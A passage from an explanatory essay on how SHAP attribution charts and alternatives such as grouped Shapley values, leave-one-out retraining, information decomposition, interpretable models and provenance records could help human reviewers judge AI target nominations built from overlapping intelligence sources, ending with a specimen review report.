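A ranked chart cannot show a tie, because software that sorts the bars by length must put one source on top even if the records give no reason to prefer it. In the earlier example, developers estimated the weights of intercepts and movement from 200 past cases, and the true weights were equal. The man's two bars would differ by more than 0.1 points in about 87% of such training runs, and one would rank first in every run. A reviewer would see a main reason and a supporting reason where there is only one shared pattern. The experiment on school results suggests that the reviewer would then mention the top source more often when explaining his decision.

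**One long bar directs checking to one source.** Interventional SHAP gives the intercepts-only rule a single bar of 2. A reviewer with only a minute would naturally open the call transcript. That would catch a translation error, but it would not show that the man had lent his phone to a cousin, because the transcript would accurately record what was said on the phone and no bar represents who was holding it.

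The reviewer might instead compare the intercepts with another source, but the overlap makes this a very weak test. Among people in the district with an intercept value of 2, about 97% of non-fighters and about 99% of fighters also have a movement value above 1. If the reviewer treats a movement value above 1 as confirmation, nearly everyone passes, and a pass multiplies the odds that the man is a fighter by only 1.02. The reviewer would probably feel surer after this careful check, despite having learned almost nothing.

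### Checking thousands of targets a day

Reviewers in a hurry are more likely to make each of these mistakes because they have less time to look beyond the chart. In Manson's account, as GZERO Media relates it, the army artillery targeter was sceptical of Maven at first, then came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen. Manson also said the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding.

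The story is a secondhand account of one targeter's experience. The account leaves out how many of the targets were wrong and whether he had checked them by other means. He had no attribution chart, so we can't tell from it how he would have used one. It does fit the fraud studies, where people worked faster once they had a score.

The fraud studies also give a rough idea of how much time a chart would add. Analysts spent 51 seconds on each case with the score alone and 67 seconds with SHAP. At 5,000 cases a day, the total would rise from about 71 hours of work to about 93, and the extra 22 hours would occupy nearly three more people on eight-hour shifts. A target should take longer to check than a card payment, and an army that did not hire those people would have to take the time from other checks, such as reading the underlying reports.

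### The case for showing an imperfect explanation

Some research is more favourable to explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether they help users, and cites studies in which they reduced overreliance and improved decisions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI system was unreliable. It adds that people are more likely to question a decision when a visual and a written explanation conflict.

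Even an inexact chart may also expose gross errors. If the longest bar belonged to the name of the analyst who entered the file, a reviewer would know at once that the classifier had learned something absurd. The survey by Kaur and colleagues offers some support for this, since people trusted the model less when scrambled charts put trivial inputs at the top. Some participants in the alert experiments also trusted a prediction less when its SHAP values looked counter-intuitive, but their accuracy did not improve.

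This is a good reason for developers to look at attribution charts while they build a classifier. It is a weaker reason for a reviewer whose sources overlap. Intercepts, movement and contacts are all sensible grounds for suspicion, so their bars would seem plausible whether the classifier used one of them or all three. Overlapping sources also rarely conflict, so the reviewer would seldom see the kind of conflict that prompts people to question a decision.

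Another defence is that the alternative, human explanation, is weak. Kovite (2019) argued in *I, Black Box*, a commentary for War on the Rocks, that people who demand explanations from military AI overrate the explanations that humans give. In one experiment she cites, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They attributed the choice to the box or their mother's habits, and nobody mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made. Kovite concluded that commanders could learn more about a decision from explainable AI than from a human subordinate.

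Kovite's argument weakens any comparison that treats an analyst's stated reasons as the truth about his thinking. It applies less well to SHAP, which calculates its answer from the program itself, although an engineer still chooses the method, baseline and fill-in rule. Kovite also quotes a warning from a paper produced by the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper calls it "fundamentally unethical" to increase trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand. The participants in the studies by Chromik and Kaur mostly did not understand those limits.

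One of Kovite's examples also suggests why human reasons can be useful even when they are not the real causes of a decision. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five American missiles was false. He later explained that a real attack would hardly consist of five missiles, that the warning system was new, that the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast and that ground radars had not confirmed it. Kovite suspects that his gut feeling mattered more. But another officer could have examined each reason without knowing anything about Petrov's mind, and the ground radars were a separate sensor that would have detected real missiles. An attribution chart shows which inputs moved the score, but not whether any of them could have contradicted the others.

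## What could reviewers be given instead?

The reviewer of the man's file needs to know what the classifier would do without a source, how much the sources repeat one another, and whether they were collected separately. Other tools can show some of this more directly than an attribution chart, but each covers only part of what the reviewer needs.

### One bar for each group of inputs

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) treats each group of inputs as a single player, so the calculation reveals or hides all of a source's inputs together. The Shapley formula stays the same, and the attributions still add up to the score minus the baseline score. Sorting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the computation by a factor of more than 10¹³, and sorting Skynet's 80 features into three sources would leave only eight combinations to evaluate.

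Grouping stops a source from gaining credit just because an engineer made many inputs from it. In the earlier example, suppose the nine inputs the classifier ignores are five movement inputs and four contact inputs, each of which gets 0.19 under conditional SHAP. Adding up the bars for each source gives intercepts 0.26, movement 0.97 and contacts 0.77, so movement comes first because it has the most inputs, although the classifier ignores it. When the sources are the players, intercepts get 0.69, movement 0.66 and contacts 0.65.

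In these figures, two thirds of the credit still goes to unused sources, because grouping does not remove the correlation between groups. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two ways of computing a group's share agree if the groups are independent and the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. They note that real data rarely meet these conditions.

Grouping features can also hide what a reviewer is looking for. If a commander has forbidden the use of a man's home village in the score and the movement group includes it, a single bar for movement would not show that the village was used.

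Another strategy is to group the most strongly correlated inputs. Aas and colleagues did this with the mortgage data, using a clustering program to sort the 28 inputs into twelve groups. Grouping works when some inputs are closely related and others are not. In the fictional district, every pair of sources has the same correlation, so a clustering program can only keep all three separate or group them all together. The single group would receive the whole 2 points, which the reviewer already knew from the score.

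The Owen value keeps a bar for each input but averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, note that current SHAP software includes it, and warn that its usefulness depends critically on how the engineer defines the groups. The table shows this dependence for the intercepts-only rule, with conditional values.

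| Sources grouped together | Intercepts | Movement | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| movement and contacts | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| intercepts and movement | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| all three | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

When the engineer groups intercepts with movement, contacts form a group of their own and come first in half of the orders instead of a third. They then get credit for predicting the intercept value, which gives them the longest bar even though the classifier doesn't use them. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, point out that changing the groups changes the game, so nobody should compare scores from different groupings.

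### Making the overlap visible

Some methods change what the bars show. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, split each conditional attribution into a direct part, from putting the value into the classifier, and an indirect part, from what that value reveals about inputs still hidden. They argue that different people need different parts. A convict who asks whether a risk score used his race needs the direct part, while a patient who asks whether losing weight would lower his heart attack risk also needs the indirect part.

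Under the intercepts-only rule, the man's 0.77 for intercepts is all direct, and his 0.62 each for movement and contacts is all indirect. Under the averaging rule, each source gets 0.26 directly and 0.41 indirectly. The ordinary conditional charts for these two rules looked almost alike, but the split charts clearly differ. A reviewer could see both which sources the classifier reads and how much they overlap. But he would have to read six numbers instead of three, the direct parts would not add up to the score, and the engineer would still have to estimate the conditional values.

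Naudot and colleagues describe an index that records the average change in the score as the first, second and third sources are revealed, regardless of which sources they are. Earlier, the highest-value, averaging and lowest-value rules all gave the man three bars of 0.67. With the average adult as the baseline, this index gives 2, 0 and 0 for the highest-value rule; 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67 for the averaging rule; and 0, 0 and 2 for the lowest-value rule.

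With conditional values, the index gives 1.87, 0.10 and 0.04 for the averaging rule, so a reviewer would see that any one source nearly determines the score and the other two add little. The intercepts-only rule gives the same three numbers, because in this form the index describes the overlap in the data, not which sources the program reads.

### Leaving a source out and retraining

Developers can measure a source's contribution to the data by retraining the classifier without it, a method called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, also covers the reverse, which is to train a model on one input or group of inputs alone and compare it with a model that has no inputs.

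Suppose the outcome the developers want to predict is exactly the average of the three inputs. The table shows how well a retrained model would predict it and what score the man would get.

| Sources available | Variation in the outcome explained | The man's score |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 100% | 2 |
| any two | 98.2% | 1.96 |
| any one | 93.3% | 1.87 |
| none | 0% | 0 |

Each source is nearly sufficient on its own, and none is necessary. Any one source alone would keep the man above the nomination threshold of 1.8. If the developers reported only the effect of leaving out one source at a time, a reviewer would see a drop of 1.8 percentage points for each and might think that none of them mattered. Reviewers therefore need to see the results of leaving out each source alongside the results of keeping only that source.

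*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) calls the small losses "correlation bias" and proposes estimating what the loss would have been if the source had been independent of the others. In this example, the loss from leaving out the intercepts would then be 21% of the variation instead of 1.8%. But the district has few people whose intercept values differ from their other values, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. *Feature Importance* (2023) shows that the margin becomes infinite when a source is perfectly correlated with the rest, and concludes that its importance then cannot be estimated.

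Whether the small loss is a bias depends on the question. It is the correct answer to a question about the data, namely how much the service would have lost by not collecting the source. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) contrasts this with shuffling one input's values among people while the model stays fixed, a measure that correlation does not affect. For the averaging rule, shuffling the intercepts adds 0.22 to the average squared error at any correlation, because the program uses them to the same extent whatever values the other inputs take.

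*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for the best possible models, a loss above zero means the source contains information about the outcome that the other sources lack. But the outcome here is a past rating. If the analysts who gave those ratings had read the same intercepts, the extra information might be about the analysts' habits rather than about who is a fighter.

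The 1.96 comes from a retrained classifier, whereas the deployed averaging rule gives the man 1.33 if his intercept value falls to 0. Retraining takes modest computation for three sources, which require six extra models, but the computation grows quickly if developers test many inputs or train each model several times to average out random variation.

### Splitting information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

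Retraining can show that sources overlap, but not by how much. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposes a way to measure the overlap, called partial information decomposition. It divides the information two sources give about an outcome into four parts: information unique to the first source, information unique to the second, redundant information available from either, and synergistic information available only from both together. For example, suppose a classifier nominates people who have exactly one of two flags, and each flag is independently assigned to half of the people at random. Neither flag alone helps predict the result, but the two together determine it.

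Standard information theory measures the total information in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. It does not determine how much of that total is redundant, so Williams and Beer had to define redundancy. For each possible outcome, they calculate how much information each source provides about it, take the smaller amount, and average over the outcomes.

Critics object that this definition compares amounts of information and ignores their content. Suppose two sources each report a different coin toss, and the outcome to be predicted is the pair of results. Each source supplies one bit about the pair, so the definition gives one bit of redundancy, although the tosses are independent. Harder, Salge and Polani argued in 2013 that the redundancy in such a case should equal the information that the sources have about each other, which is zero here. Bertschinger and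 colleagues proposed a definition in 2014 that meets this requirement for two sources, but Rauh and colleagues proved the same year that it can't be extended to three or more within Williams and Beer's scheme without making some parts negative. This matters for a system that fuses three sources, for which the scheme has 18 parts, or four, for which it has 166.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang et al., 2023) applies the two-source version to machine learning. It estimates the four parts for datasets that combine types of data, such as text and images, and uses the results to help choose a suitable model. A developer could use the same approach to check whether intercepts and movement data overlap across a district, but the result would be an average over many people and would not describe one man's file.

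Even a perfect estimate could mislead a reviewer about corroboration. Suppose half of the people in a set of files visited an arms depot, and each file contains two reports that are each right 90% of the time. In some files the second report copies the first, and in others two collectors worked separately and their errors are independent.

| | Second report is a copy | Reports are separate |
|---|---|---|
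| Unique information | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant information | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Synergistic information | 0 | 0.21 bits |
| Chance of a visit if both reports claim one | 90% | 98.8% |

Williams and Beer's definition and Bertschinger's both give these numbers because they calculate redundancy from how each report relates to the outcome and ignore how the reports relate to each other. The benefit of a second, separate report appears as synergy. A reviewer who saw 0.53 bits of redundancy could not tell whether two collectors agreed or one report had repeated the other.

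### Asking the classifier directly

To answer the question about the model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simplest approach, changing the inputs and running the classifier again. They calculate how many runs are needed to test, with a guarantee, whether small changes to ten inputs can alter the output. If the output never changes faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and without false alarms, that a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

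Reviewers usually ask narrower questions. Withdrawing three sources singly, in pairs and all together takes seven runs. The table shows some of the results for four possible rules, with the man's values at 2.

| Change to the file | Intercepts only | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| intercepts set to 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
| movement set to 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
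| all three set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| intercepts redrawn from similar people: chance that he stays on the list | 60% | 90% | 100% | 60% |

The last row uses realistic altered cases. The software draws replacement intercept values from people who share the man's movement and contact values, and counts how often the score stays at 1.8 or above. An intercept value of 0 is nearly five standard deviations below the average for such people, and only about one in 2.5 million of them would have a value that low. If the classifier was learned from data, its score at that point is an extrapolation, and reviewers should be told this.

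Under the highest-value rule, the man stays on the list whichever single source the reviewer withdraws, so the nomination looks robust. If all three inputs came from one phone that the man had lent out, all three would be wrong together, and the relevant result is the row where all three are withdrawn and the score falls to 0. The software can run that query, but the reviewer can't tell from the numbers that he should ask for it.

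Somebody also has to choose the alterations. A reviewer under pressure to approve could keep trying alterations until one left the score largely unchanged. An army could prevent this by fixing the list of alterations in advance and running all of them for every nomination.

### Separate scores joined by a visible rule

Developers could build a classifier that people can read, so that it needs no explanation. Each source would have its own score, and a simple published rule would combine them. The reviewer would see 2 for intercepts, 2 for movement and 2 for contacts, and would know that the target score is their average.

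Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in places, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be the model itself. She also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate, finding that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful measurements. For example, a short list of rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as the COMPAS risk score. She adds that when a dataset allows many equally accurate models, some of them are probably simple.

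The claim about accuracy has limits, some of which Rudin acknowledges. It concerns data whose inputs already have a meaning, unlike call recordings and drone video. Neural networks would probably have to turn these into source scores, so the reviewer could read the rule that combines the scores but not see how the networks produced them. Separate scores also discard patterns that span sources. If fighters typically make a certain kind of call and then travel within the hour, a classifier that uses both streams together could learn this pattern, but an average of two separate scores would miss it.

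In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings. They found that understanding did not depend directly on whether the model was a black box or a type that researchers call interpretable.

A readable rule gives an exact answer to the question about the model, but it does not remove the overlap between sources. Suppose the army required two sources to exceed 1.8 before nominating anyone. About 3.6% of ordinary adults exceed 1.8 on a given source. If two given sources were independent, 0.13% would exceed it on both. With a correlation of 0.9, 2.2% do, about 17 times as many. The rule would appear to require corroboration, but most people who passed on one source would also pass on the other.

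### Why corroboration needs a record of origin

None of these methods can establish that the sources corroborate each other, because they all work from the input values. Suppose two men both have a value of 2 for intercepts, movement and contacts. One man's values all come from a single handset. For the other, the service intercepted a radio, a drone followed his vehicle, and an informant listed his contacts. The classifier gives both men the same score. SHAP, grouped attributions, retrained models and direct queries also start from those values, the classifier and the population, so they return the same results for both men.

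A strong correlation across the district is a good reason to suspect that sources share an origin, and with reliable records of who was a fighter, statisticians could estimate how much weight overlapping sources deserve on average. But the correlation doesn't show where one man's readings came from. Separately collected sources can be strongly correlated because they record the same way of life, and two inputs from one phone, such as battery level and number of contacts, can be almost unrelated.

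Each input has to carry a record of its origin from the moment of collection. A useful record would identify the device, the collector, the time and any earlier report from which the input derives. Software could then trace every input back to its first observation, count the separate origins behind a score, and recalculate the score without each origin in turn, instead of without each source. General tools for this already exist. The World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 PROV standard, for example, gives programs a common way to describe which items derive from which others.

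Analysts who lose track of where their information came from can end up relying on a false account. In 2005, the US commission that reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

Records of origin also have limits. Services often hide their sources from one another for good reasons, so an allied report may arrive without its history. A code that reveals only whether two reports share an origin would partly solve this. Unless the software preserves a report's origin, a summary loses it, as with the district briefing that repeated an intercepted call. A record can show that a reading came from a certain handset, but not who was carrying it. Reports with separate origins can still support the wrong conclusion, as in the earlier case of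 the family home.

### A specimen report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. It covers the exact output being explained, the grouping of inputs, the baseline, the rule for hidden inputs, the sampling method, the properties the method satisfies, the sources of random variation, two kinds of test, and the known failures that might apply. They illustrate it with a credit-risk model that has 14 inputs, 1,000 reference cases and a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71. They call the checklist a proposal, not a standard the field has adopted.

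The checklist is for researchers, and a reviewer would need only part of it. The reviewer would also need to know whether an equally accurate classifier would produce a different explanation and whether the inputs share an origin, neither of which the checklist covers. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing unstable rankings, designed with the European Union's AI Act in mind, but that law does not apply to military systems.

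The report below applies these ideas to the man in the fictional example. It assumes that the army has deployed the averaging rule and that all three inputs come from one handset.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin of the inputs | One handset supplied all three. Separate origins: 1. Nobody has confirmed who carried it. |
| Score | 2.00. The army nominates at 1.80 or above. The score is not a probability. |
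| What the score implies | If one adult in a thousand is a fighter, about 8 or 9 of every 1,000 people with these readings are fighters. |
| Rule | The average of intercepts (2), movement (2) and contacts (2). |
| Baseline | The average adult in the district, who scores 0. Another comparison group would change the attributions. |
| Removal rule | Hidden inputs take values from the whole population, regardless of the known inputs (interventional SHAP). |
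| Attributions | Intercepts 0.67, movement 0.67, contacts 0.67. |
| Ties | The sources tie. A classifier that read only one of them would also give this man 2.00. |
| Overlap | Each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9. Any one source explains 93.3% of the variation in the score. |
| Without the intercepts | 1.33 if the true value is 0, which would be very unusual beside his other readings. 1.96 if it is typical of people with those readings. |
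| Without the handset | 0. He would not be on the list. |
| Evidence from elsewhere | None on file. |

The origin comes first because a reviewer with little time may read only the top of the page. The attributions take up one row, with the tie noted beneath them so that nobody ranks the three equal bars. The other items on Sarpong and Commey's checklist, such as the results of technical tests, would stay in the developers' file, where an investigator could find them after a strike.

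If the deployed classifier used only intercepts, the attributions would be 2, 0 and 0, and the score without the intercepts would be 0 or 1.89. The rows for ties, overlap and origin would hardly change, because they describe the evidence, which does not depend on the classifier. For a classifier learned from data, the entry on ties should come from several retrained models and include the number the developers trained.

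Nobody has tested a report like this on reviewers. The experiments with attribution charts suggest that some people would skim it, or become more confident without making better decisions. A fair test would compare it with the score alone and with a plain list of the underlying records. It should also include files with several separate origins, to check whether reviewers treat them differently from files with a single origin.

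The report also takes time to read and depends on information that the army may not have. If there is no record of where a district briefing came from, the first row should read "origin unknown", and the software should not count that briefing as a separate source. For the man in the example, the reviewer could use the first and last rows to decide what to do next, such as asking who was carrying the phone or requesting an observation that doesn't rely on it.
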